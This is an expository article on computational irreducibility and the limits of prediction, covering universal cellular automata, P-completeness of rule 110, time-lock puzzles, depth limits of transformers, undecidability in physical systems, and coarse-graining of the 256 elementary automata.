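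They also show that universal automata differ in more than speed. Some can run a universal Turing machine in one region of the grid but cannot imitate the whole grid of every other automaton. Some reversible automata, in which every step can be undone, have this limitation. Cotler and colleagues also built a universal automaton in which no active pattern can copy itself without limit, although the automaton can run any program, including one that simulates reproduction. It has many moving heads like those of Turing machines, and a head stops permanently if it meets another head or enters a cell that another head has marked.

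### Between simple and universal

If Wolfram is right, almost nothing lies between the obviously simple and the universal. Intermediate levels do exist in theory. In 1956, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed undecidable problems that are strictly easier than the halting problem. They built two lists of numbers in stages, adding numbers at each stage to make some program give a wrong answer about one list, even if the program can look up anything in the other. Whether a number ever joins a list is a halting question, so if one list were enough to solve the halting problem, it would also be enough to settle the other list, which the construction rules out.

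Wolfram replies, in Wolfram Science's *Intermediate degrees*, that such a system looks intermediate only when one considers just its input and final output, and that universal components are at work inside it. This reply has some formal support, since the standard constructions do not yield an intermediate process under a definition that considers the whole run. However, Sutner (2002) constructed one-dimensional cellular automata for which deciding whether one row ever leads to another can have any of these intermediate levels of difficulty. Joosten considers the known examples so artificial that they are unlikely to occur in nature. If so, the principle allows for them as exceptions because it covers only "almost all" processes.

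Decidable problems raise a more practical difficulty for the principle. The program described earlier that solves chess on an $n$ by $n$ board always stops, so it isn't universal, but it needs exponential time and its behaviour isn't obviously simple. Joosten excludes such cases by counting only undecidable processes as intermediate. For prediction, though, the difference between polynomial and exponential time may matter more than whether the process is universal.

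### How common universality is

Wolfram counted four universal rules among the 256 simplest automata and expected a fair fraction of the others to be proved universal eventually. The four are equivalent, since the other three are rule 110 with left and right exchanged, black and white exchanged, or both. More than twenty years later, no one appears to have proved any of the remaining 252 universal, including rule 30.

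Universality can come from even simpler parts. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigns rules 36, 37 and 5 to successive cells in a repeating order. Each rule on its own soon freezes or falls into a regular oscillation. Together they imitate rule 110 exactly if the blocks 100 and 000 stand for white and black. The imitation takes three times as many cells and steps. From random starts on rows of at least 256 cells, between 91% and 100% of runs settled into imitating rule 110. Imitating the rule is much easier than running a program on it, which still requires Cook's carefully spaced gliders.

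Noise is a further obstacle. Noronha estimates that a stretch of $L$ blocks stays free of errors only if each cell's chance of flipping at random in a given step is below about $0.16/L^2$. For 1,000 blocks, that is about one in six million. A physical system with similar rules could therefore be universal in theory but too noisy to carry out a long computation.

Joosten suggests that we should expect universality in nature because a process that can simulate its neighbours may be able to absorb or use them, and so outlast them. He presents this as an analogy with natural selection, not a proof. He also names two influences that favour simplicity. Complex processes break down when energy or materials run short, and large numbers of random events average out into regular patterns.

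### Whether the principle could fail

Wolfram accepts that some part of the principle could be wrong. He says it could conflict with observation as a law of nature, be a mistaken deduction as an abstract claim, or prove useless as a definition. He also admits that its general form may seem vague. In a note for mathematicians, he explains that he starts from intuition and derives specific results from it, while they would start from definitions.

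This matters more because Wolfram does not accept precise versions of the principle as tests. He expects almost any statement open to ordinary mathematical proof to be "largely irrelevant" to the true principle. A proof that rule 30 is not universal should count heavily against him, yet he could call rule 30 an exception or say that the proof used the wrong definition. Joosten is more forgiving and compares "almost all" to the second law of thermodynamics, which also holds only for almost all processes. The comparison helps Wolfram less than it seems to, because physicists can calculate how improbable a violation of the second law is, while there is no agreed way to measure what share of all processes a given exception represents.

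The phrase "obviously simple" is no more exact. Shalizi complains that Wolfram never gives a numerical measure of complexity and instead relies on whether a pattern looks interesting and passes standard tests for randomness. A process can meet both criteria and still have a shortcut. For example, a device could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and print the results. If the cipher is good, nobody without the key can tell the output from random digits, but anyone with the key can compute the billionth entry without computing the others.

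## Processes that more processors cannot speed up

Nobody has proved that rule 30 has no shortcut, but complexity theorists can precisely state the related question of how many rounds a computation needs when many processors each take one step per round. Running rule 30 for $n$ steps takes about $n^2$ cell updates. A machine with one processor per cell can update a whole row at once, so it finishes in $n$ rounds. For some automata, adding even more processors reduces the number of rounds to far below $n$.

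### Rounds, processors and the class NC

Rule 90 is one of these automata. For any starting row, the colour of a cell after 1,000 steps can be computed from 1,001 starting cells, each of which has a binomial coefficient. The colour is the sum modulo 2 of the starting cells whose coefficient is odd. A separate processor can check each coefficient with the binary-digit test described earlier. The processors then add their results in pairs, add those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds instead of 1,000. Moore's *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* describes a wider family of "quasi-linear" automata that a parallel machine can predict $t$ steps ahead in about $\log t$ or $\log^2 t$ rounds.

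The class **NC** contains the yes-or-no questions that a parallel machine can answer, for an input of length $n$, with the number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of $\log n$ and the number of processors by a fixed power of $n$. The limit on processors is essential because a machine with exponentially many could give every possible course of a computation its own processor. That would be impractical even for small inputs, since a row of only 300 cells has more possible colourings than the observable universe has atoms.

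Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of polynomially many by taking their steps in turn. No one knows whether P contains anything more. The standard candidate for a problem in P but not in NC is the circuit value problem, which is to determine whether a loop-free network of logic gates outputs true or false for given inputs. A parallel machine can evaluate all the gates in one layer at once, but it has to finish that layer before starting the next, and no one knows a general way to skip layers.

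The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and every other problem in P can be reduced to it quickly in parallel. Without the speed requirement, the reduction could solve the problem itself and output a trivial circuit with the same answer. If any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be, and Moore and Machta, in *Internal Diffusion-Limited Aggregation*, consider that almost as surprising as P = NP. Most theorists therefore believe that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, but no one has proved it.

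Even if P and NC differ, a P-complete problem may still allow a substantial speed-up. For example, a method that predicted $t$ steps in $\sqrt{t}$ rounds would predict a million steps in a thousand rounds. Such a method would not contradict the conjecture that P and NC differ, because $\sqrt{t}$ grows faster than any power of $\log t$.

### Predicting rule 110

Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that the prediction problem for rule 110 is P-complete. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, defines the problem as deciding whether a given cell is black after $t$ steps, given the starting row and $t$ written in unary. Unary notation uses $t$ marks, so the input is at least $t$ symbols long. If $t$ were written in decimal, a million would take only seven digits, and simply running the automaton would count as exponential time.

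Cook's simulation of Turing machines took exponential time, so it could not serve as a reduction, but the polynomial-time simulation that replaced it can. A cyclic tag system reads only the first symbol of its string, so the hard part is finding the symbol under the Turing machine's head. In Neary's construction, the system goes through the string repeatedly, each time marking every second tape symbol that is still unmarked, with the count arranged so that it always skips the one under the head. On a tape of 1,000 symbols, about 11 passes leave only that symbol unmarked. Simulating $t$ steps of a given machine then takes at most about $t^2 \log t$ steps.

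So if P and NC differ, no machine with polynomially many processors can predict rule 110 from every starting row in a number of rounds bounded by a power of $\log t$. This is weaker than irreducibility, but it is a theorem about a specific, very simple rule, and it assumes only one well-studied conjecture. The proof requires a free choice of starting row because the reduction encodes the circuit there. The centre column of rule 30 grows from a single black cell, which cannot encode a circuit, so this kind of proof cannot settle the Rule 30 prizes.

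Other simple rules can also simulate circuits. Moore studied a three-dimensional automaton in which each cell takes the majority colour among itself and its six neighbours, which means at least four of the seven. He laid out stable "wires" of black cells with a trough along which a signal can travel. Where three wires meet, the central cell of an AND gate has two black neighbours from the start, so it turns black only when signals arrive on two wires. In an OR gate it has three, so one signal is enough. Predicting this automaton is therefore P-complete. In one dimension the same majority rule is easy to predict, because any block of two or more cells of one colour never changes. Griffeath and Moore, in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, obtained a similar result for a two-dimensional rule in which a cell turns on when exactly three of its neighbours are on, and then stays on for ever. Its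 patterns grow "ladders", which serve as wires and can turn or block one another.

### Growth models with and without shortcuts

In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Machta applies the same measure to physics. He defines the depth of a physical system as the number of parallel rounds needed to generate one of its typical states from random numbers by the fastest possible method. Depth can differ greatly from total work. By his deliberately crude estimate, simulating the Sun takes about ten million times as much work as simulating the Earth's biosphere, because the Sun is much larger. But the biosphere has about a thousand times the depth, because accidents from early in the history of life still affect its present state.

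Some processes have far less depth than their rules suggest. Invasion percolation models water pushing oil out of porous rock. Every site in the rock has a random resistance, and at each step the water enters the bordering site with the lowest resistance. Each step depends on the shape left by all the earlier ones, so following the rules directly takes $N$ rounds to build a cluster of $N$ sites. One can instead replace the resistances with suitable random waiting times, so that a site fills once it has been on the border for its waiting time. Finding the cluster then means finding the quickest routes through a network, which a parallel machine can do in about $\log^2 N$ rounds with $N^3$ processors.

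Diffusion-limited aggregation (DLA) has no known shortcut of this kind. Particles wander in from far away, one at a time, and stick where they first touch the cluster, which grows into a branching shape like frost. Predicting the cluster from a list of the particles' paths is P-complete. One algorithm still saves some time by adding all the particles at once and then removing those whose paths cross the place where an earlier particle has stuck. For $N$ particles in two dimensions, it takes about $N^{0.58}$ rounds, or roughly 3,000 for a million particles, ignoring constant factors.

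In internal DLA, particles start at the centre and stop at the first empty site they reach. Moore and Machta proved that predicting the result is as hard as evaluating any circuit built from comparators, gates that output the smaller and the larger of two inputs. These circuits cannot copy a signal, just as a particle cannot test whether a site is empty without leaving it filled. Theorists doubt that the worst case is in NC, but the problem is probably not P-complete either.

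The worst case looks hard, but the typical case is much easier. Internal DLA clusters are almost always nearly circular, so Moore and Machta's algorithm starts by guessing a circle and then repairs the gaps and overlaps. According to Machta, it takes about 10 parallel steps for a cluster of 10,000 particles and 13 for one of 40,000. Simulating 10,000 particles one at a time takes about 100 million steps. It is unclear from the data whether the number of parallel steps grows as a power of $\log N$ or as a small power of $N$, but either way the algorithm needs far fewer steps than simulating the particles one at a time.

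### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, used sequential computation to encrypt a message, such as a sealed auction bid, so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. A short key that takes one computer a month to guess would not work, because a thousand computers could search for it a thousand times faster. They instead chose repeated squaring, in which the solver squares a number, divides by a fixed modulus, keeps the remainder and squares that.

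With a modulus of 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give

$$4,\ 16,\ 25,\ 9,\ 4,\ 16,\ 25,\ 9,\ 4,\ 16.$$

Ten squarings raise 2 to the power $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can find the result modulo 77 faster. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler, the powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every $(7-1) \times (11-1) = 60$ exponents. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the result is $2^4 = 16$.

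With such a small modulus, the results soon repeat in a cycle of four. A real puzzle uses the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and its cycle is far too long to find by waiting for a repeat. The puzzle's maker can use the primes to compute the result of a trillion squarings with only a few thousand multiplications. The maker then uses that result to hide the key to the message, and destroys the primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings in order, and extra computers hardly help. Rivest and colleagues compare this to having a baby, which two women cannot do in four and a half months. A faster computer does help, so the puzzle fixes the number of squarings more reliably than the time they take.

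Rivest later set a public puzzle of this kind, LCS35, which he expected to last about 35 years. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he congratulated two parties who had just solved it, about 15 years early.

No one has proved that the squarings must be sequential, or that factoring large numbers is hard. If both are true, the same public numbers define a process that takes a few thousand steps for someone who knows two primes and a trillion for someone who doesn't. An observer who finds no shortcut in a process may therefore be missing a single fact. Knowing that a shortcut exists would not help the observer find it, because everyone who attempts a time-lock puzzle already knows there is one.

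### Neural networks of fixed depth

The units in one layer of a neural network work at the same time, but each layer needs the results of the layer before. The network's width therefore corresponds to the number of processors, and its depth to the number of rounds. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has the same number of layers however long its input is. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, requires more sequential computation and cannot come from added parallel computation alone.

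The argument starts from earlier proofs that transformers and several other designs, with fixed depth, polynomial width and limited numerical precision, can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve if some gates take a majority vote of their inputs. TC⁰ lies inside NC, so if P and NC differ, no such network can solve a P-complete problem at every input size in one pass. A much wider network might, but its width would have to grow exponentially with input size.

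The limit applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back runs the network again for each new word, so its number of rounds grows with the length of the text. Liu and colleagues prove that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, do not gain the same advantage if the underlying network is in TC⁰ and well trained. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps, so for outputs of a fixed size, a constant number of steps comes close enough to the final result. The proof does not cover outputs whose complexity grows with the problem.

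The evidence cited comes from other researchers' experiments. In a simulated humanoid walking task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total length. These results fit the hypothesis but do not rule out other explanations. A vote among independent attempts is a crude way to use parallel computation, and depth also changes how a network learns.

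Liu and colleagues sometimes claim more than the theory supports. They call fixed-depth networks "provably incapable" of solving these problems in general, but the proof assumes an unproved separation of complexity classes. They also write that predicting rule 110 requires simulating every step, but P-completeness does not rule out large savings. They acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give good enough approximate answers. The theory also concerns problems that grow without limit, so a school word problem with six dependent steps could fit within the layers of an ordinary transformer.

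### What quantum computers change

A quantum computer could open a time-lock puzzle, because Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time and would recover the missing primes. Most problems lack a structure that such an algorithm can exploit. When the only way to find the right candidate among $N$ is to test them, Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs about $\sqrt{N}$ tests. For a formula with 100 variables, that reduces about $10^{30}$ tests to about $10^{15}$. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum method relying only on tests can do substantially better. Grover's tests have to run one after another, so dividing the search among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times faster, while 100 ordinary computers speed up an ordinary search a hundredfold.

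Quantum computers should be much better than ordinary ones at simulating large quantum systems, but no general method lets them skip ahead in time. In 2007 Dominic Berry and colleagues proved a "no fast-forwarding" theorem, which shows that any general method for simulating a quantum system for a time $t$ must consult the system's description a number of times at least proportional to $t$. They designed a system that, after a time proportional to $N$, reveals whether a list of $N$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. Even a quantum computer must look up at least half of the bits to determine this, so a much faster simulation is impossible. Unlike the results based on P-completeness, this theorem does not rely on an unproved conjecture, but it counts only look-ups and applies only to methods that work for every system. Particular systems can still have shortcuts. For example, if a system returns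 to its starting state at regular intervals, anyone who knows the interval can divide $t$ by it and simulate only the remainder.

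## Undecidable questions about physical systems

For some idealised physical systems, no algorithm can answer certain questions about the future in every case, even with unlimited time. Researchers usually prove this by encoding a computer in the system, so that "will the particle ever reach this region?" has the same answer as "will this program ever stop?" The second question is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program, so no algorithm can answer the question about the particle in every case either.

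### A computer in the digits of a position

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that a single moving particle can act as a universal computer. The digits of its position store the entire tape of a Turing machine. Moore used binary digits, but decimal digits work the same way.

Suppose the machine's states have numbers from 1 to 9 and its tape contains 0s and 1s. Let the digits of $x$ record the tape to the left of the head, reading outwards. Let the digits of $y$ record the state, then the symbol under the head, then the tape to the right. If the machine is in state 2 and reads a 0, with two 1s to its left and one to its right, the point is $(0.11,\ 0.201)$. Suppose the instruction for this case is to write a 1, move right and enter state 3. There are now three 1s to the left and the head is on a 1, so the point has to move to $(0.111,\ 0.31)$.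 The following formula does this:

$$x' = \frac{x+1}{10}, \qquad y' = 10\,(y-0.2)+0.3.$$

The same formula works whatever else is on the tape, as long as the machine is in state 2 and reads a 0, which means $y$ lies between 0.20 and 0.21. Each instruction therefore squeezes a block of the plane in one direction, stretches it in the other and moves it. The machine has finitely many instructions, so a finite number of blocks is enough. If state 9 is the halting state, the program stops exactly when the point enters the strip where $y$ is at least 0.9.

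In Moore's physical version, a particle passes upwards through a plane at the point $(x, y)$, and mirrors bring it round to cross the plane again at $(x', y')$. Two parabolic mirrors with the same focus can widen or narrow a beam, which provides the stretching and squeezing. If the machine is universal, no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the particle will ever enter the halting strip. Moore showed that it is also undecidable whether the particle's motion is periodic, and even whether the system is chaotic.

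Moore's question stays undecidable even when the starting coordinates are known exactly as fractions, so chaos itself is not the obstacle. In an example he simulated, small errors grew more slowly than exponentially.

The construction needs extraordinary precision, because each cell of the tape takes up another digit. If the plane were a metre wide, the tenth decimal digit would correspond to about the width of an atom. Moore called his systems "somewhat contrived", although he thought that three bodies moving under gravity might plausibly be as complex.

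### Billiards and fluids

Moore's billiard was three-dimensional, and he argued that systems with fewer dimensions might be too simple to compute. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proved that a single point-sized ball on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine. Each state of the machine has its own line across the table, and the point where the ball crosses the line encodes the tape and the position of the head. In each corridor between lines, parabolic walls move the head, and a wall of tiny slanted segments reads the tape by sending the ball left for a 0 and right for a 1. If the program halts, the ball hits a wall at a right angle and retraces its path, so whether a path is periodic is also undecidable.

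The table is bounded, but its walls contain infinitely fine detail. Reading the cell $k$ places to the right of the start requires $4^k$ wall segments for each symbol, each $3^{-(3k+2)}$ times as wide as the line. For $k = 10$, there are about a million segments for each symbol, and if the line were a metre long, each segment would be narrower than a proton.

Miranda and Ramos argue that the result matters for real mechanics because a ball in a smooth but very steep force field moves almost like a billiard ball. But this approximation holds only for finite times, and the undecidable question has no time limit. The approximation alone is therefore not enough to prove that any question about the smooth system is undecidable.

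Fluids can also compute. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a three-dimensional flow that obeys Euler's equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Like Moore's map, it keeps the head in one place and shifts the tape. For any program, one can calculate a starting point and a region such that a particle drifting from that point enters the region if and only if the program halts. The starting point must again be exact, and the particle may have to drift for an unlimited time. Everett (2026), in *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I*, traces part of the interest in such flows to Terence Tao, who had suggested using a fluid that computes to show that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction, can blow up.

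### The spectral gap

The best-known undecidable question in physics concerns the spectral gap, which is the difference between the lowest energy a quantum system can have and the next lowest. The gap governs much of the system's behaviour at low temperatures. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) considered particles on a square grid with the same interactions everywhere, described completely by a few finite tables of numbers. They showed that no general algorithm can decide from the tables whether the gap stays above some fixed size as the grid grows without limit, or whether the energies above the lowest one become continuous.

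Cubitt and colleagues designed an interaction for every whole number $n$. One of its entries contains an angle whose binary digits encode $n$. The system's lowest-energy state records a computation that reads these digits and then runs a universal machine on them. Reaching the halting state adds energy, but the amount added by a single run shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. To amplify it, they add a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, each with its own copy of the computation. If the machine halts, the number of squares large enough for it to reach the halting state grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total energy added. The system then has a gap of at least 1, in units where the strongest interaction is at most 1. If the machine never halts, there is no gap.

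This result depends on precision and size, but not on time. Changing the last binary digit of the angle would give the machine a different program. The grid must also be infinite, since a computer can calculate the energy levels of any finite grid to whatever accuracy is needed. Still, the theorem rules out a general method for extrapolating from finite samples, because the program might halt only on a grid larger than any that has been studied.

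Cubitt and Perez-Garcia, with Johannes Bausch and Angelo Lucia, later proved a version for one-dimensional chains, but it is very fragile. Markers divide the chain into segments, each with its own run of the program. A segment of $w$ sites lowers the energy by at most $1/2^{2^w}$, which for ten sites is less than $10^{-308}$. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, added a small energy penalty for each marker. However small this penalty is, it outweighs the energy reduction from long segments, and checking chains up to a certain fixed length then settles the question for every $n$. The theorem does not show that every imperfection makes the gap decidable, because they chose this disturbance to break the construction, and the chain's original designers had argued that some other small changes would leave it intact.

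### Finite systems and finite times

Forecasters usually want to know what a finite system will do by a certain date. A computer can in principle answer any such question by simulating the system up to that date. If the system is continuous, the computer needs a sufficiently accurate starting state, and the question has to allow some margin of error. Without that margin, any finite accuracy might be too low to tell whether a particle barely touches a boundary or just misses it.

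If a deterministic system has a finite number of states, even questions without a time limit are decidable, because a machine with $S$ bits of memory must halt or start to repeat itself within $2^S$ steps. Undecidability therefore requires infinitely many distinct states. These come from the infinitely many digits of a position in Moore's system and the two-dimensional table, and from an infinite grid in the spectral gap result.

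### What noise does to the encoding

Information stored in the digits of a particle's position is easily lost if anything disturbs the particle. In the decimal version of Moore's map, a random nudge of one millionth at every step would scramble the digits from about the sixth onwards, destroying nearly all of the tape.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, turned this observation into theorems about the share of time a system spends in each region in the long run. Without noise, this can be impossible to compute. Rojas, Stefano Galatolo and Mathieu Hoyrup had already constructed computable one-dimensional systems for which no algorithm can calculate any of the steady distributions. The first theorem assumes that the possible states form a closed and bounded part of a finite-dimensional space and that the system follows a computable rule.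 After each step, noise shifts the state to a random point within a distance $\varepsilon$. For almost every $\varepsilon$ greater than zero, an algorithm can then compute all the basic steady distributions, and every other steady distribution is a mixture of these. Noise keeps the basic distributions well apart, so there are finitely many of them and an exhaustive search finds them all.

Two further theorems limit the running time:

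- If the rule takes polynomial time to compute and there is only one steady distribution, the time needed for an error of $\alpha$ grows as a power of $1/\alpha$. Each extra decimal digit then multiplies the work by a constant factor.
- If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule is also easy to integrate, digits beyond the noise level are much cheaper. The time grows only as a power of the number of digits.

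In both cases the constants depend on the system and the noise level, and they could be very large.

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas proposed a general explanation in *Space-Bounded Church-Turing Thesis and Computational Tractability of Closed Systems* (2015). They define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one moment to the next. For a point on a line of length 1 with noise of size $\varepsilon$, this is about $\log_2 (1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Noise of one millionth leaves about 20 bits, enough to tell apart roughly a million states. Their "space-bounded" version of the Church-Turing thesis holds that a physical system with $s$ bits of memory can solve only problems that a computer could solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of $s$, however long the system runs.

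This is a postulate, although Braverman and colleagues proved matching results for some classes of noisy systems. In *New limit to the Church-Turing thesis accounts for noisy systems* (2015), Braverman said that evidence against the postulate would be particularly exciting because it would point to devices that overcome their apparent limits on information.

The theorems apply to long-run statistics, whereas Moore asked whether one particular path ever enters a region. With bell-curve noise on a bounded space, his question is trivial because every step has at least a small chance of landing in the region. The particle will almost certainly get there eventually, whatever program its starting point encodes.

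Computers work despite noise because they keep their 0s and 1s far enough apart that small disturbances don't matter. But each extra bit needs extra hardware, so a computer with an unlimited tape would need unlimited space. The theorems exclude such a machine by requiring a bounded set of states. Researchers have constructed a noise-resistant universal system with only a few dimensions, but it extends over an unbounded domain.

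### Decidable but too slow

Even when a question is decidable, answering it may take too long to be useful for forecasting. A machine with 100 bits of memory can take up to $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$, before it halts or repeats a state. Simulating that many steps at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

The space-bounded thesis does not remove this difficulty, because it limits memory, not time. A system with many parts can have a very large memory even if each part is noisy, and some problems that need only a moderate amount of memory appear to need exponential time. The long-run statistics may also describe a future too distant to matter. For bell-curve noise of size $\varepsilon$, Braverman and colleagues use a bound of about $e^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ steps on the time a system takes to settle down. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is more than $10^{43}$ steps.

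Everett studies questions about physical systems with a built-in time limit and margin of error. The problem is to decide whether any of $2^n$ starting points, described by a short formula, leads into a given ball after exactly $n$ steps. For the systems Everett considers, a computer can check a single starting point in polynomial time by simulating the $n$ steps. Checking all of them takes exponential time, and there may be no faster method. Everett proves that if every method for such a problem takes exponential time, the system must have positive topological entropy. This means that the number of paths an observer with limited precision can tell apart grows exponentially with time.

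Nobody has proved that such hard cases exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. When time and precision are finite, the limit on prediction is therefore a conjecture about running time, not an unconditional impossibility theorem.

### Whether undecidability spreads

Some recent papers make much broader claims about undecidability. In *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, Bulin (2025) argues that undecidability spreads through a system to every part that plays a functional role in an undecidable computation, and that this limits science and knowledge in general. The theorem behind this claim is much narrower, because it assumes that the whole system is undecidable and that its output can be computed from the output of one part together with other computable information. That part must then be undecidable, since the whole system would be computable if the part were.

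The theorem is correct, but it follows directly from the fact that combining computable functions gives another computable function. It also assumes that everything outside the chosen part is computable, so all the undecidability must come from that part. Suppose a hypothetical device determines whether any given program halts, then reverses its answer if the program's text has an odd number of symbols. The component that counts symbols affects every answer, yet it is trivial to predict. The theorem does not apply to this component because the rest of the device is not computable.

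Bulin also concludes that models of the parts cannot approximate an undecidable whole, but the theorem does not support this because it covers only exact answers over an infinite set of inputs. Any question about a finite set of inputs is computable, since a program can store a table of the answers. In Moore's billiard, each bounce is easy to calculate although the particle's eventual fate is undecidable.

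Ganguly claims that no reasoning system can compute, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. In the proof sketch, Ganguly states that this would require checking the predictor at every future time and that the task is related to the halting problem. But Ganguly doesn't show how to turn a program into an environment whose prediction horizon would reveal whether the program halts, the step that Moore's encoding of the tape supplies. The claim also conflicts with the paper's own formula for the horizon, which implies that the error must exceed the tolerance no later than a definite time. If the constants are known, the search for the horizon can stop at that time.

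## Predictable summaries of unpredictable details

An office room contains about $10^{25}$ air molecules. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But if a piston slowly halves the volume of a sealed box of air at constant temperature, the pressure predictably doubles. This follows from the law for a dilute gas, $pV = nRT$, where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. Pressure is predictable because it combines so many impacts that their individual differences almost cancel. For $N$ molecules, the fluctuations are about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the average, or about one part in three trillion for this room.

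Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses the gas law to argue that the usual message of computational irreducibility is misleading. In his view, irreducibility reflects our failure to find the right variables. But the law describes the gas as a whole and can't be used to predict where one molecule will be in a minute.

### When a summary has its own law

Coarse-graining means replacing detailed states with summaries and asking how the summaries evolve. Let $f$ be the rule that advances the detailed state by one step, and let $P$ be a map that gives every detailed state a summary. Some different states must share a summary, since otherwise $P$ would discard nothing. The summaries have their own law if there is a rule $g$ and a number of steps $T$ such that, for every state $x$,

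$$P(f^T(x)) = g(P(x)).$$

On the left, the system runs for $T$ steps and an observer then summarises the result. On the right, the observer summarises the starting state and applies $g$ once. If the two results always agree, they also agree after any number of repetitions, so a forecaster can discard the details at the start.

Many natural summaries fail this test. One example is the number of black cells in each row of rule 90, which makes a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Two adjacent black cells become four after one step, but two black cells with a white one between them become two. The number at one step therefore does not determine the number at the next, so no rule $g$ exists, even though rule 90 itself has an efficient shortcut.

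The gas law meets the condition only approximately. If all the molecules were heading for the same corner, the pressure might look normal for a moment and then deviate sharply from the law. Such arrangements are so rare that physicists can ignore them.

### The experiment on 256 automata

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for summaries of the 256 simplest cellular automata that meet the condition exactly, from every starting row. They gave a fuller account in 2006 in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Their procedure has three steps:

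1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells. In $N$ steps a cell can affect only cells up to $N$ places away, so a block and its two neighbours determine what that block becomes. Run the rule for $N$ steps from each of the $2^{3N}$ possible colourings of three blocks, and record the new middle block.
2. Choose a map that gives each of the $2^N$ possible blocks a summary colour.
3. Compare all the cases in which the three starting blocks have the same summary colours. If the new middle block always has the same summary colour too, the results form the table of a coarser automaton. If not, try another map or another block size.

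Each cell of the coarser automaton stands for $N$ cells of the original, and each of its steps covers $N$ steps.

Rule 146 is a good example because it produces apparently random patterns. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black in the summary only if all three cells were black.

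This works because three adjacent cells can all be black after a step only if those three cells and the cell on each side were black before it. If the middle cell had been white, exactly one of its neighbours would have been black, and that neighbour would have turned white because it had a white cell beside it. The middle cell must therefore have been black, which means that both its neighbours were black. Those neighbours could stay black only if the next cells out were also black. Going back three steps, the requirement grows to nine cells, which are exactly the block and the blocks on either side. Conversely, nine adjacent black cells always leave the middle three black after three steps.

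In the summary, a block is black if it and both its neighbours were black, and white otherwise. This is rule 128, under which every black region shrinks by one block at each end per step. One can therefore predict whether a block will be entirely black after 3,000 steps of rule 146, without simulating those steps, by checking whether it and the 1,000 blocks on each side are entirely black at the start.

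For typical starting rows, however, this forecast contains little information. If coin tosses set the colours, a block is entirely black with probability 1/8 at the start, 1/512 after three steps and 1/32,768 after six. The summary soon turns almost all white, while disorder continues inside the blocks it counts as white. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a small change to such a block can spread without limit through the detailed pattern and never appear in the summary.

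Some summaries are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. The number of cars in each block of two cells is a valid summary. Its three colours correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A forecaster can use it to follow the jams without tracking individual cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 automata. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. Resistance to coarse-graining does not match apparent complexity very well. Rules 30, 45 and 106 look random, but Wolfram classes rule 154 among the automata with periodic or nested patterns.

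### What happened to rule 110

Israeli and Goldenfeld found two kinds of summary for rule 110, which is universal, but neither makes its interesting behaviour predictable. Some later accounts suggest a stronger result. *Prediction* describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at the coarser level, and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) makes much the same claim.

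One kind of summary uses blocks of five cells and counts a block as black only if its pattern is 01010. This pattern can occur only in the starting row, because no row produces it. The summary is therefore white everywhere from its first step onwards. This forecast is always correct, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

The other kind merges block patterns when the difference between them has no lasting effect. With blocks of six cells, it eliminates one of 64 patterns, and with blocks of twelve, it eliminates 1,131 of 4,096. The coarser automaton is more compact but still reproduces all of rule 110's long-run behaviour and is just as complex.

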